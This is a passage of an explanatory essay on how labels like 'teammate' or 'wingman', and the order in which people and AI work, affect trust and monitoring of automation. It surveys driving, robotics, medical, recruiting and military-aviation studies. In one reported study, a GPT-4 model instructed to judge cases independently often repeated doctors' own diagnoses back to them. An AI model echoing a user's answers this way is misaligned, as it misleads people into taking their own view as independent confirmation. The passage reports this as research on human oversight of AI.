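The beliefs about collisions and curves were false, and someone who acted on either could crash. In groups of about 45 people, roughly 19 in one group held the false belief about collisions, compared with 2 in the other. But the training changed along with the name, so the experiment can't show how much of this difference the name caused. It is better evidence about the combined effect of the name and training, and an employer who introduces a program as a teammate usually changes more than the name too.

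Experience didn't correct the drivers' misunderstandings either. The AAA Foundation found that people tended to become more confident in the system after driving with it, and that many of the differences between the groups persisted or grew. Yet 42% of the AutonoDrive group said afterwards that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Drivers can recognize that a name exaggerates without knowing which of the supposed abilities the system lacks.

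IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes a survey of about 600 regular users, roughly 200 owners for each of three systems. In it, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Super Cruise ranked first here, although people unfamiliar with the systems had found Autopilot the more reassuring name. After months of use, what a car lets its driver do may matter more than what it is called. The groups also differed in age and sex, and television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the name.

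Regulators have acted without waiting for an experiment that isolates the effect of a system's name. In December 2025, the California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading. By October 2026, Tesla was calling its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Comparing drivers on the two continents would not test the name by itself, because the version that Dutch regulators approved is also more restrictive than the American one.

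These names are very different from "teammate". "Autopilot" and "AutonoDrive" suggest how much of the driving the machine does, whereas "teammate" describes a relationship without indicating ability, since a trainee is a teammate too. "Driving Assistant Plus" is closer to a role name, and fewer drivers thought hands-free driving was safe with it than with "Autopilot". A role name might therefore lower people's expectations if the role is a junior one.

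Tesla's cars also show that a manufacturer can follow the defenders' design advice and still choose a misleading name. Johnson and Vera praised Tesla in 2019 for taking the driver's role seriously. Drivers could adjust the following distance and influence lane changes, and the car warned them if they let go of the wheel. Yet the system's name misled people the most about what they still had to do.

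### A colleague named Paul, a tool named PR-5

An experiment with an industrial robot comes closer to testing whether team language makes a machine's limits harder to notice. Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, had 51 people solve the Tower of Hanoi with a robot arm. In this puzzle, players move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The robot pointed to a peg, the participant picked up the top disk, and the robot pointed to where it should go. Participants had a printed copy of the best solution and had to press an emergency button if the robot departed from it.

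Written instructions introduced the robot either as a colleague named Paul, with humanlike characteristics, or as a tool with the model name PR-5 and some technical specifications. The arm and its movements were the same under both descriptions. After a first round without errors, the robot made one mistake. For some participants it pointed to the wrong peg, and for others it also broke the rules by suggesting that they place a larger disk on a smaller one.

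People trusted Paul neither more nor less, both before working with the robot and after its mistake, although Roesler had predicted they would trust him less. The mistake lowered average trust from 85 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Paul and PR-5 did differ on one measure, perceived transparency. After the mistake, participants rated statements such as "The way the system works is clear to me" on a four-point scale. Paul averaged 3.02 and PR-5 averaged 2.59, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, although Paul was in fact no easier to understand. Roesler calls this a "double-edged sword", because people who feel that they understand a robot may be working from a wrong idea of it. If the result is right, it is close to what the critics fear, since someone who thinks a machine's workings are clear has less reason to ask where it might fail.

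There are several reasons to doubt the result:

- The sample was small, and smaller than Roesler had planned. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.75 points, so the true effect could be slight. For the same reason, the lack of a difference in trust doesn't rule out one of half a standard deviation.
- Transparency was one of four scales in the questionnaire. If the introduction had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one difference this strong would be about 4%, treating the scales as independent. Roesler also tested the type of mistake and its combination with the introduction, which makes 12 tests and raises the chance of a result this strong somewhere to about 12%.
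- Participants didn't see Paul as any more humanlike than PR-5. Roesler's explanation is that a humanlike description brings to mind what people know about dealing with other people, which makes a strange machine feel familiar. This is hard to maintain if the description didn't make the robot seem more human.

The word "colleague" might have affected the ratings in some other way, for instance by making the robot seem cooperative. It is also possible that Paul's introduction had no effect and that the technical specifications made PR-5 seem harder to understand. An introduction with neither a name nor specifications would have helped distinguish these explanations. Because participants rated the robot only after it had failed, the difference might reflect how people make sense of a colleague's mistake, not how clear the robot seemed while it was working properly.

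The experiment doesn't show whether anyone watched Paul less carefully, because Roesler required every participant to press the button after the mistake to make sure they had all noticed it. That was sensible for a study of trust after failure, but it meant the experiment couldn't test whether participants would notice the mistake unprompted, which matters most for the argument about hidden limits.

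### From a wrong belief to too little monitoring

The second of the four steps has the best support, at least for machines from a few years ago, and both sides accept it.

The first claim has only indirect support. The driving studies show that a name can accompany false beliefs about a machine, and the companion video changed which mental capacities people attributed to language models. Lyons and colleagues also describe interviews with workers about technology the workers considered intelligent. About a third saw it as a teammate, for reasons that included its agency and the way it communicated. But these workers may have chosen the word because the machine already behaved like a teammate, whereas the critics argue that the word creates the expectation. According to HR Reporter, Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, puts the share of workers who view AI as a coworker at 90%.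 If so many people use the word, it may no longer raise expectations very much.

Direct evidence is hardest to find for the third step, that operators don't notice what is missing. Roesler's transparency ratings come closest, but they measure how clear a robot seems, and a person who finds a robot clear can still spot its errors. A better test would give two groups the same machine with a specific limitation, call it a teammate for one group and a tool for the other, and ask both what it would do in situations it can and can't handle. The AAA Foundation asked this kind of question about a driving system, using curves and collisions.

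Operators might also monitor a machine too little even when they understand its limits. Many of the car owners in the IIHS survey had needed to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they weren't supposed to do. Despite seeing the limits for themselves, large shares of them were still comfortable treating the car as self-driving. Too much trust also seemed a poor explanation for why managers checked an "AI employee's" drafts less well.

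The driving experiment offers some behavioural evidence for the last step. Some participants took five seconds or more to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control, and a car on a motorway travels more than 130 metres in that time. Slow responses were more common in one group, apparently the people who had learned about AutonoDrive. But the groups' training differed here too, and neither name used team language.

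Less monitoring isn't always bad, either. Lyons and colleagues want people to see an autonomous aircraft as benevolent so that they can work with it without "dysfunctional monitoring and second guessing". They are right that a screener wastes her time searching every bag again if a program has already found everything she would find. But if the program can't detect explosives, she should look for them herself, as the critics say. A display that showed what the program had and hadn't checked would help her decide when to search, whatever her supervisor called the program.

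The effect could be real but too small for most experiments to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the word leads 15 in every 100 operators to believe wrongly that the machine is backing them up, and that a fifth of those 15, or 3 operators, skip a check because of it. If 10% would have skipped the check anyway, an experiment has to distinguish 13% from 10%. That takes about 1,800 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Roesler had about 25. An airport with thousands of screeners might still care about the difference, since each of those operators would skip the check believing the machine had done it.

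## Does it matter whether the AI advises, reviews or decides?

A supervisor who calls the baggage program a teammate may also give it more responsibility, such as the first look at every bag or permission to clear bags by itself. A new procedure is harder for the screener to ignore than the word "teammate" because it changes her work, including what she sees, when she sees it and what happens if she does nothing. Some experiments on the "role" of an AI have changed its title and others have changed the procedure. Changing the procedure has had clearer effects on what people do.

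### Four ways to divide the work

The same screener and the same program could share the work in any of these ways:

1. **The program advises first.** It analyses the X-ray and marks anything suspicious. The screener sees the image with the marks on it and decides whether to open the bag.
2. **The program comments afterwards.** The screener studies the plain image and records a decision. The program then shows its own result, and she keeps her decision or changes it.
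3. **The program drafts and the screener approves.** The program fills in "clear" or "search". The screener presses one button to confirm this or another to change it.
4. **The program decides and the screener may override.** The program sends each bag on or diverts it for a search, and the belt keeps moving unless she stops it.

If the program comments after the screener has made her judgement, that judgement is on record and the program couldn't have influenced it. If the program advises first, she still has to decide, but she never sees the bag without the program's marks. If she approves the program's draft decisions, she can finish the job without forming a view of the bag, and if the program decides and she can only override it, she can finish without looking. She might agree with the program on 95% of bags in all four arrangements, but in the last two her agreement would be much weaker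 evidence of what she thought of the bags.

### Subordinate, peer or supervisor

*Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004) had 292 students collect parts from a storeroom with a partner called Chip, and varied only Chip's job title and appearance. Chip was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a silver box. A hidden operator drove the robot and spoke for it. Written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor, but the operator didn't know which and followed the same script every time.

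The task contained five snags, such as a drawer with too few connectors of the right colour. Chip had better information about these than the student did, so Hinds and colleagues measured reliance by whether students consulted him. Afterwards every pair received the same invented scores, and the students rated how much credit and blame their partner deserved. These are the averages for the robots:

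| Robot's title | Reliance (1 to 5) | Credit (1 to 7) | Blame (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.08 | 3.83 |

The students noticed the titles, since those with a robot supervisor saw themselves as less in charge. But they did not rely on a supervisor more than on robots with other titles, and the published figures make an increase of more than about 0.1 points unlikely. However, reliance was near the top of the scale for everyone, so it had little room to rise. Consulting the robot was also always sensible, so the experiment can't show whether a higher-ranking title makes people follow bad advice.

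The robot's title did affect blame. Students blamed a robot supervisor more than a robot peer or subordinate, by about half a standard deviation, and gave it less credit for the same scores. Hinds and colleagues compare this to the comic strip *Dilbert*, in which bosses are undeserving and at fault for most things. Their robot supervisor showed no special skill, so a more impressive one might have received less blame and more credit. A title, like the "AI employee" label in smaller firms, may change whom people blame more easily than how they work.

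Few experiments cast a language model as an assistant, peer, expert or reviewer while keeping everything else the same. Such experiments might give a different result from Hinds's, because a language model can argue for its answer, while Hinds's robot did little more than say which drawer to open.

### Who goes first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, instead varied when people saw the AI's results. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's results and could revise their diagnosis.

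The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Findings just below and just above 60% should be much alike, so comparing them helps isolate the flag's influence. Radiologists who saw the AI's results first reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a difference of 28 points. For radiologists who diagnosed first, the difference was 15 points, from 25% to 40%.

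Seeing the AI first made radiologists agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. For the findings that experts are least likely to dispute, the published accuracy figures imply the following rates of agreement:

| | AI shown first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 38% | 34% |
| d′ | 2.06 | 1.97 |

The two groups were about equally good at separating right from wrong advice. They differed in their criterion, or how readily they agreed with the AI, as in the invented example of the mechanic and the "teammate" that diagnoses engines. The differences and the groups were small, and the form defaulted to "no", so many of the agreements about absent findings took no thought. Still, the pattern fits anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and don't move far enough away from it. Accuracy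 was 91% with the AI first and 90% with it second. The AI scored 94% by itself, so agreeing with it more often did no harm on average.

Diagnosing first had a different drawback, as the radiologists then made little use of the AI, which limited how much it could help. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed. They called its help useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. The extra step didn't add time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

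People who judge a case before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon a correct answer when the advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last case. Among those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% got that case right at first, but only 43% were still right after they saw the assessment and had to confirm or modify their judgement. Among those who saw the AI's assessment first, 34% were right at the same step. The nine-point difference could easily be chance, though the groups were too small to rule out a real benefit from judging first.

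Agudo and colleagues emphasise another comparison, between people who had not yet seen the bad advice (66%) and people who had (37%). This shows that bad advice does harm, but it is weaker evidence about whether the order of work protects the final decision. Counting only wrong acceptances can also miss some of the damage. In their results, only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong verdict, but another 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong because the statements clearly pointed one way.

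*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people who decided first, and then saw an explanation contrasting two answers, overrelied about as much as people who got ordinary explanations. The researchers had expected less overreliance, based on earlier research.

### A second opinion that copies the first

The order of work can change a chatbot's advice as well as the person's response to it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working out their own diagnosis. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% by themselves and 82% after consulting it. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but doctors who consulted the AI first scored significantly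 better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The doctors who answered first had to paste their answers into the chat. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. The figure was 3% when the model had not received a doctor's answers. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation, even though the model was partly repeating the doctor's answers. The baggage program avoids this problem because it examines the X-ray without receiving the screener's judgement.

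Doctors who answered first also treated the model more like a person, thanking it more often and writing things like "Yes, that is a great thought". Everett and colleagues noticed this when they analysed the transcripts, so it is weaker evidence than the scores. Still, it suggests that the order of work can make a model feel more like a colleague even when its label stays the same.

The person and the AI can form independent opinions if neither sees the other's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests an arrangement in which they judge each case separately and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, except where people were barely better than chance. According to the paper, advice is less effective because people don't distinguish right from wrong advice well enough and take too little of it overall. However, separate judgement requires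 a third opinion whenever the first two differ.

### Time and the willingness to ask

In a different setting, answering first can make people use an AI more. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. One group could consult ChatGPT from the start and got 49% right. Another group answered first, then saw the puzzle again with ChatGPT available. Their score rose from 38% to 67%, and they sent ChatGPT about twice as many questions as the first group. Struggling with a puzzle may have convinced them that they needed help. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the result concerns underreliance and can't show whether answering first protects people from an AI's mistakes.

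The radiologists hardly changed their minds after diagnosing first, but the puzzle-solvers often did after answering first. The radiologists were experts doing their usual job, and the AI gave them a score without a reason. The puzzle-solvers were members of the public who had chosen to ask, and a good explanation of a puzzle shows why the first answer was wrong. A rule about whether the person or the AI should go first probably doesn't transfer between these kinds of work.

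The best order also depends on how much time people have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. With 10 minutes, people who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone. With 30 minutes, the result reversed, and those who had the model from the start also remembered less of the documents. A rushed screener may therefore benefit most from a program that goes first, but may also be the most easily misled by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made an AI's estimates more influential in pathology.

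### Approving what the AI has done

Government officials are commonly asked to approve an AI's output. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and asks officials to confirm or modify the rating. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Because officials never record their own rating first, nobody can tell how much of their agreement comes from judgement rather than habit.

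Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how an AI's quality affects the effort people put into checking it. In his field experiment, which HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* summarises, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some worked alone, and others had an AI that they knew was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate. Recruiters with the 85% AI worked faster and left more to the machine than those with the 75% AI, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel". Those with the 75% AI spent longer on each application and made better decisions.

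It is partly sensible to check a more accurate AI less. If accuracy applies to each résumé, a recruiter can expect about 11 mistakes in 44 résumés from the worst AI, between 6 and 7 from the middle one, and less than one from the best, so checking all of the best AI's work will usually turn up nothing. The middle AI still left several mistakes to find, and recruiters seem to have reduced their checking by more than its improvement justified.

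These recruiters formally received advice and made the decisions themselves. But a recruiter who selects whichever candidate the AI recommends is in effect approving its choice. Requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee that the person makes one, because the screen looks the same whether the recruiter is deciding or approving.

This also suggests that a label could do harm. If "teammate" makes an AI seem more accurate than it is, people might check its work less, as the recruiters did, but without the better output that partly made up for this in the recruiters' case. However, the recruiters were responding to a stated accuracy, which a label doesn't provide. Most managers who reviewed an "AI employee's" drafts also checked them as well as they checked a tool's.

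### Which cases to automate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines which cases a person needs to see at all. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements were true or false. They could search Google, and an AI fact-checker gave them the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities were calibrated, so about 95% of the statements rated at 95% were true.

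Call the AI's probability *x*, and let V(*x*) be the share of statements people classify correctly when they see that probability. An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule for automation is then:

- If max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is greater than V(*x*), let the AI decide.
- Otherwise, give the case to a person.

Participants scored below the AI when it was confident, although they could have matched it by copying its answers. If people used the AI perfectly, they would never score below it, and automation would gain nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that people are right about 90% of the statements the AI rates at 95%. Over 100 such statements, they make ten mistakes and the AI alone makes five. When the AI rates a statement at 50%, it does no better than chance, and someone with a search engine can do better.

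In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probability. The researchers predicted the accuracy of five policies from their first round of data, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy measured in a second round. Once the AI had decided the confident cases, showing people its probability for the rest barely improved accuracy, since an uncertain prediction carries little information. When a person had to decide every case, showing the probability did improve accuracy, and a signal with three levels, like a traffic light, worked about as well as the exact number.

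The method assumes that people respond only to the probability and not to the words around it, so the researchers kept their wording neutral. A teammate label would test that assumption. If people followed a 95% rating more closely when it came from a "teammate", V(*x*) would be higher for confident cases and there would be less reason to automate them. There would be more reason to automate them if the label made people follow the rating less closely. The label can't affect checking on cases that the AI decides alone, because nobody checks them.

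Automation also needs probabilities that match how often the AI is right, which some AI systems don't provide. The best division of work between people and AI also changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the model they used, the best policy would still send a substantial but much smaller share of statements to people, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

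### Too little attention and too little agreement

Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have followed their AI too readily, while the fact-checkers followed theirs too little. The same person can make both mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but still gave their own opinion too much weight against it. Someone who glances at a statement, feels sure that it is false and overrules the AI's rating of 95% has both checked too little and trusted their own judgment too much.

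People respond too little to an AI for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave the AI about the right weight but overestimated their own knowledge. Moehring, interviewed in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), describes another experiment with more than 225 radiologists, who judged their own knowledge about right but gave the AI too little weight. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of them, but access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. Access made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Moehring attributes the harm to the radiologists treating the AI's output as independent information, although it was based on the same X-ray and much of it was information they already had.

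Neither experiment tested a label, but one that raises trust in an AI might help the radiologists, who underrated it, at least when it was confident. It would do less for the fact-checkers, whose main problem was overrating themselves.

### Letting a machine act alone

People may be willing to take a machine's advice but object to letting it decide. Public policy reflects this objection. Agudo and colleagues note that rules on automated decisions emphasise a citizen's right not to be subject to a fully automated one. Behavioural evidence that directly compares advising with deciding is harder to find.

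*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to comparing an AI that advises with one that decides. In its trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents. On some questions an agent could answer by itself, and if it was wrong, the whole team lost the chance to answer. On others, the players gave an answer, saw the agents' suggestions and then chose a final answer. Teams could mute an agent, which stopped it from answering by itself but left its suggestions visible. One agent interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the agent.

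Teams muted their agents often, at rates from 30% to 100% depending on the theme of the round, and still adopted their suggestions on many of the other questions. This looks like resistance to machines that act alone, but the players had good reasons. The agents were wrong in 29% of the answers they gave by themselves, compared with 20% for the humans, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the agents on. Most mutings also came later than the best moment, which is not what one would expect from people with a strong dislike of machines that decide. (When teams did mute too early, they did so by a wide margin.)

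A wrong answer from an agent acting alone also had worse consequences than a bad suggestion that the team could reject. Even someone with no prejudice against machines would reasonably demand more accuracy before letting one act alone. To show a separate aversion to machines that decide, an experiment would have to make errors equally serious in both roles.

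## Does calling an autonomous combat aircraft a wingman affect pilots' trust?

Air forces are starting to buy aircraft that act on their own for parts of a mission, and pilots and officials often call them wingmen. None of the pilot studies below tested the effect of that word alone, but they show a good deal about what leads fighter pilots to trust a machine, mostly concerning how well it works.

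### What the word carries over

Fighter pilots usually fly in pairs or fours. One pilot leads, and a wingman flies nearby, follows the leader's plan and watches the parts of the sky that the leader can't see. Pilots call this mutual support because each aircraft protects the other. The leader also relies on the wingman's judgement if the radio fails or an enemy appears unexpectedly. Both pilots risk being killed. The wingman is usually the junior of the two and leads only after more training.

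An uncrewed aircraft takes on some of these duties. It can give mutual support by carrying extra sensors and missiles or by jamming enemy radar, but its judgement covers a narrower range of situations than a human wingman's. Scielzo and Lin (2025) report in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* that in 2022 the US Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board described such aircraft as cheaper than crewed ones and able to carry out high-level orders autonomously, which reduces the pilot's workload. The pilot assigns a task, and the aircraft determines how to fly it. Most of the shared risk disappears by design, so that a commander can send the aircraft where nobody would want to send a person.

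### From "loyal wingman" to "collaborative combat aircraft"

Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) used the name "Loyal Wingmen" for drones that would help pilots evade enemy fighters and air defences. In Lee and See's terms, "loyal" describes the aircraft's purpose, not its performance.

TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* explains that these aircraft are now commonly called collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs. "Collaborative" is still team language, but the noun now refers to an aircraft instead of a person. People still use "wingman" in conversation and in headlines, including TWZ's own. Australia made a similar change in 2022, when the Royal Australian Air Force changed the name of Boeing Australia's uncrewed fighter from Loyal Wingman to MQ-28A Ghost Bat.

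The American programme has moved quickly from prototypes to production. In June 2026 the US Air Force cleared its first CCAs for production, awarding contracts to General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It awarded separate contracts for the software that flies the missions (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). In September the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, named the FQ-42A "Vengeance" and the FQ-44A "Fury" (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). The service now plans a fleet of at least 500 by 2032, more than in its recent plans (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). In early December Singsit (2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*) reported that a prototype had launched an air-to-air missile in a test.

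Officers who expect to fly with these aircraft often use trust between human pilots as the standard. Mark Jbeily, a US Navy tactics instructor, told TWZ that naval aviators must be able to trust drone wingmen as much as human ones. That goal is reasonable only if the drones become as dependable as human wingmen.

### Trust in an aircraft that flies its own pilot

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is the best-known attempt to measure fighter pilots' trust in AI. It uses dogfights, close-range battles in which two aircraft try to get behind each other.

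Pilots can't practically fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, so the researchers inferred trust from physiological and behavioural signs. An autonomous agent controlled the aircraft, or appeared to, while the pilot on board worked on another task and could take over at any time. A briefing published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, lists physiological signs such as heart rate, sweating and eye movements, and behavioural signs such as taking back control or neglecting the other task. A pilot who kept looking up to check on the fight presumably trusted the agent less than one who kept working.

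Some of the flights used the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated control inputs for this jet, and a safety pilot carried them out.

In one set of live flights, nine pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School each managed a mission while monitoring an agent that was flying their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked up to check on it and how hard they were working. These measures agreed with what the pilots reported about their trust, but the researchers left for later work the question of whether any pilot trusted the agent too much or too little. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* describes ACE's planned next step as comparing pilots' trust with the actual capabilities of the dogfighting software.

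Attention is also an ambiguous sign of trust. A pilot may stop checking the agent because the other task has become urgent. Workload mattered more than trust for Ranes and colleagues' aviators, so researchers who use glances to measure trust could easily confuse the two.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, in which pilots used a system that guided their attention between the autonomous agent and their other work. Pilots did their tasks better with it, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. The extra trust may have been justified even though the system didn't improve the agent's flying, because a pilot who knows when to check the agent is better placed to catch an error.

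ACE also flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can control it, in real dogfights against a crewed F-16. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that engineers sometimes changed the flight control software within a day, and that the aircraft never violated the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight. The flights are evidence that the software deserved some trust, but they don't show how much pilots trusted it.

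In all of these flights the pilot was aboard the aircraft and would have crashed with it, whereas an uncrewed wingman flies separately. A pilot on board has a strong reason to check the software, and that reason is much weaker if a mistake would destroy only an empty aircraft. Shared fate also influenced the students in Nass and colleagues' study, so results from ACE may not transfer to an uncrewed wingman.

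### Directing four aircraft from one cockpit

Simulator studies more closely resemble how pilots will use CCAs. Scielzo and Lin put 14 experienced military pilots and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator, where they directed four CCAs against enemy air defences. Each mission had five possible targets, some of them decoys. The CCAs combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for each target, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check a score by looking at each aircraft's readings. After every decision, they learned whether they had hit a real target.

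Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the recommendations were good or started out good, and 2.37 in the two where they were bad or started out bad. Participants also followed good recommendations more often than bad ones. Part of this is calibration, since participants were told the truth after each decision and adjusted.

Scielzo and Lin also suggest that first impressions persisted, because trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed partway through a mission. This conclusion is less certain because their list of conditions is inconsistent with their text about which recommendations were accurate in two of the four missions.

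Reported trust was again only sometimes related to behaviour. Participants' trust ratings during the missions did not significantly predict whether they followed recommendations, but their scores on a questionnaire after each mission did (r = 0.48). Good recommendations probably raised both the questionnaire scores and how often participants followed the recommendations, so the correlation doesn't show that trust caused them to comply.

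Everyone in this experiment received the same description of the aircraft they directed. Another simulator experiment varied what pilots heard, and it comes closest to testing labels in this field. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues had 13 experienced fighter pilots monitor four simulated CCAs and choose one for a strike. Each pilot flew six scenarios, four of which included an aircraft that made errors.

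The pull-down effect, in which one unreliable aircraft reduces trust in the reliable ones, was not significant. The pilots judged each aircraft separately, but the unreliable aircraft added to their workload.

Lyons and his colleagues also gave some of the aircraft different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, expecting this to help pilots tell them apart. This had no detectable effect on the pilots' attitudes or behaviour. Lyons told Dolan that he was surprised, and that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care about the differences. An experiment with only 13 pilots would also miss an effect of half a standard deviation more often than not, even if every pilot saw both versions. The names distinguished one CCA from another but didn't present any of them as more or less of a teammate.

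### What pilots expect of an autonomous wingman

Before any of these aircraft existed, Air Force researchers interviewed 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about the biggest barrier to trusting each of two future systems. One would steer a fighter away from a collision with another aircraft. The other, an "autonomous wingman", would fly itself under the lead pilot's direction.

Pilots worried about the collision system's performance, including whether it would interfere when they flew close to another aircraft on purpose and whether its data links would be reliable. With the wingman, they worried most about extra workload. They also worried about its reliability, the lack of a human decision-maker, and whether it could adapt to a situation nobody had planned for. Some mentioned the question of who would be accountable for it.

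The same pilots therefore judged one machine as equipment and the other partly as a decision-maker. The word "wingman" may have encouraged this, but the machines also differed, since one only had to avoid collisions and the other had to handle many tasks. A pilot would have good reason to ask about a drone's judgement even if its makers called it a remote weapons carrier.

The answers are some evidence that "wingman" doesn't make pilots assume humanlike judgement, because these pilots heard the word and immediately pointed out that no human would be making the decisions. But they seemed to want the aircraft to think like a person, which could disappoint them later. *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human-AI teaming* found that pilots compared an AI teammate to a child who can't yet bear moral responsibility, and expected to become less forgiving as the AI matured.

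### How pilots came to trust a safety device

F-16s already have a system that can take control from the pilot, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), and nobody presents it as a partner. When Auto-GCAS predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it levels the wings, pulls up hard and gives control back. It exists because pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns or lose track of which way is up. Pilots can switch it off, so it only saves lives if they are willing to leave it on.

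*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three rules in order of priority: the system must do no harm, it must not impede the pilot, and it must avoid the ground, which was the reason for building it. To satisfy the second rule, test pilots flew towards the ground in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. Engineers used these flights to work out how late the system had to act to avoid annoying pilots.

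Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose main reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also mentioned its reliability, a pair of arrows on the display that come together as the system gets ready to act, and its use of the same manoeuvre they had learned to fly. None of these reasons concerns the machine's character or role.

Ordinary squadron pilots were slower to accept the system. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

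| | Surveyed | Interviewed | Activation rate | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| Year 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| Year 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | Very high and universal |

In the first year, the system made errors, pilots knew little about it, and some units flew with it switched off. The error reports gradually gave way to stories of "saves", in which the system had pulled up an aircraft that would otherwise have crashed. By 2016 it had saved four pilots, Lyons said in Air University's *Performance Wing team researches human machine trust*. A video of one save, involving a student pilot, spread through the squadrons in what Lyons calls the tipping point.

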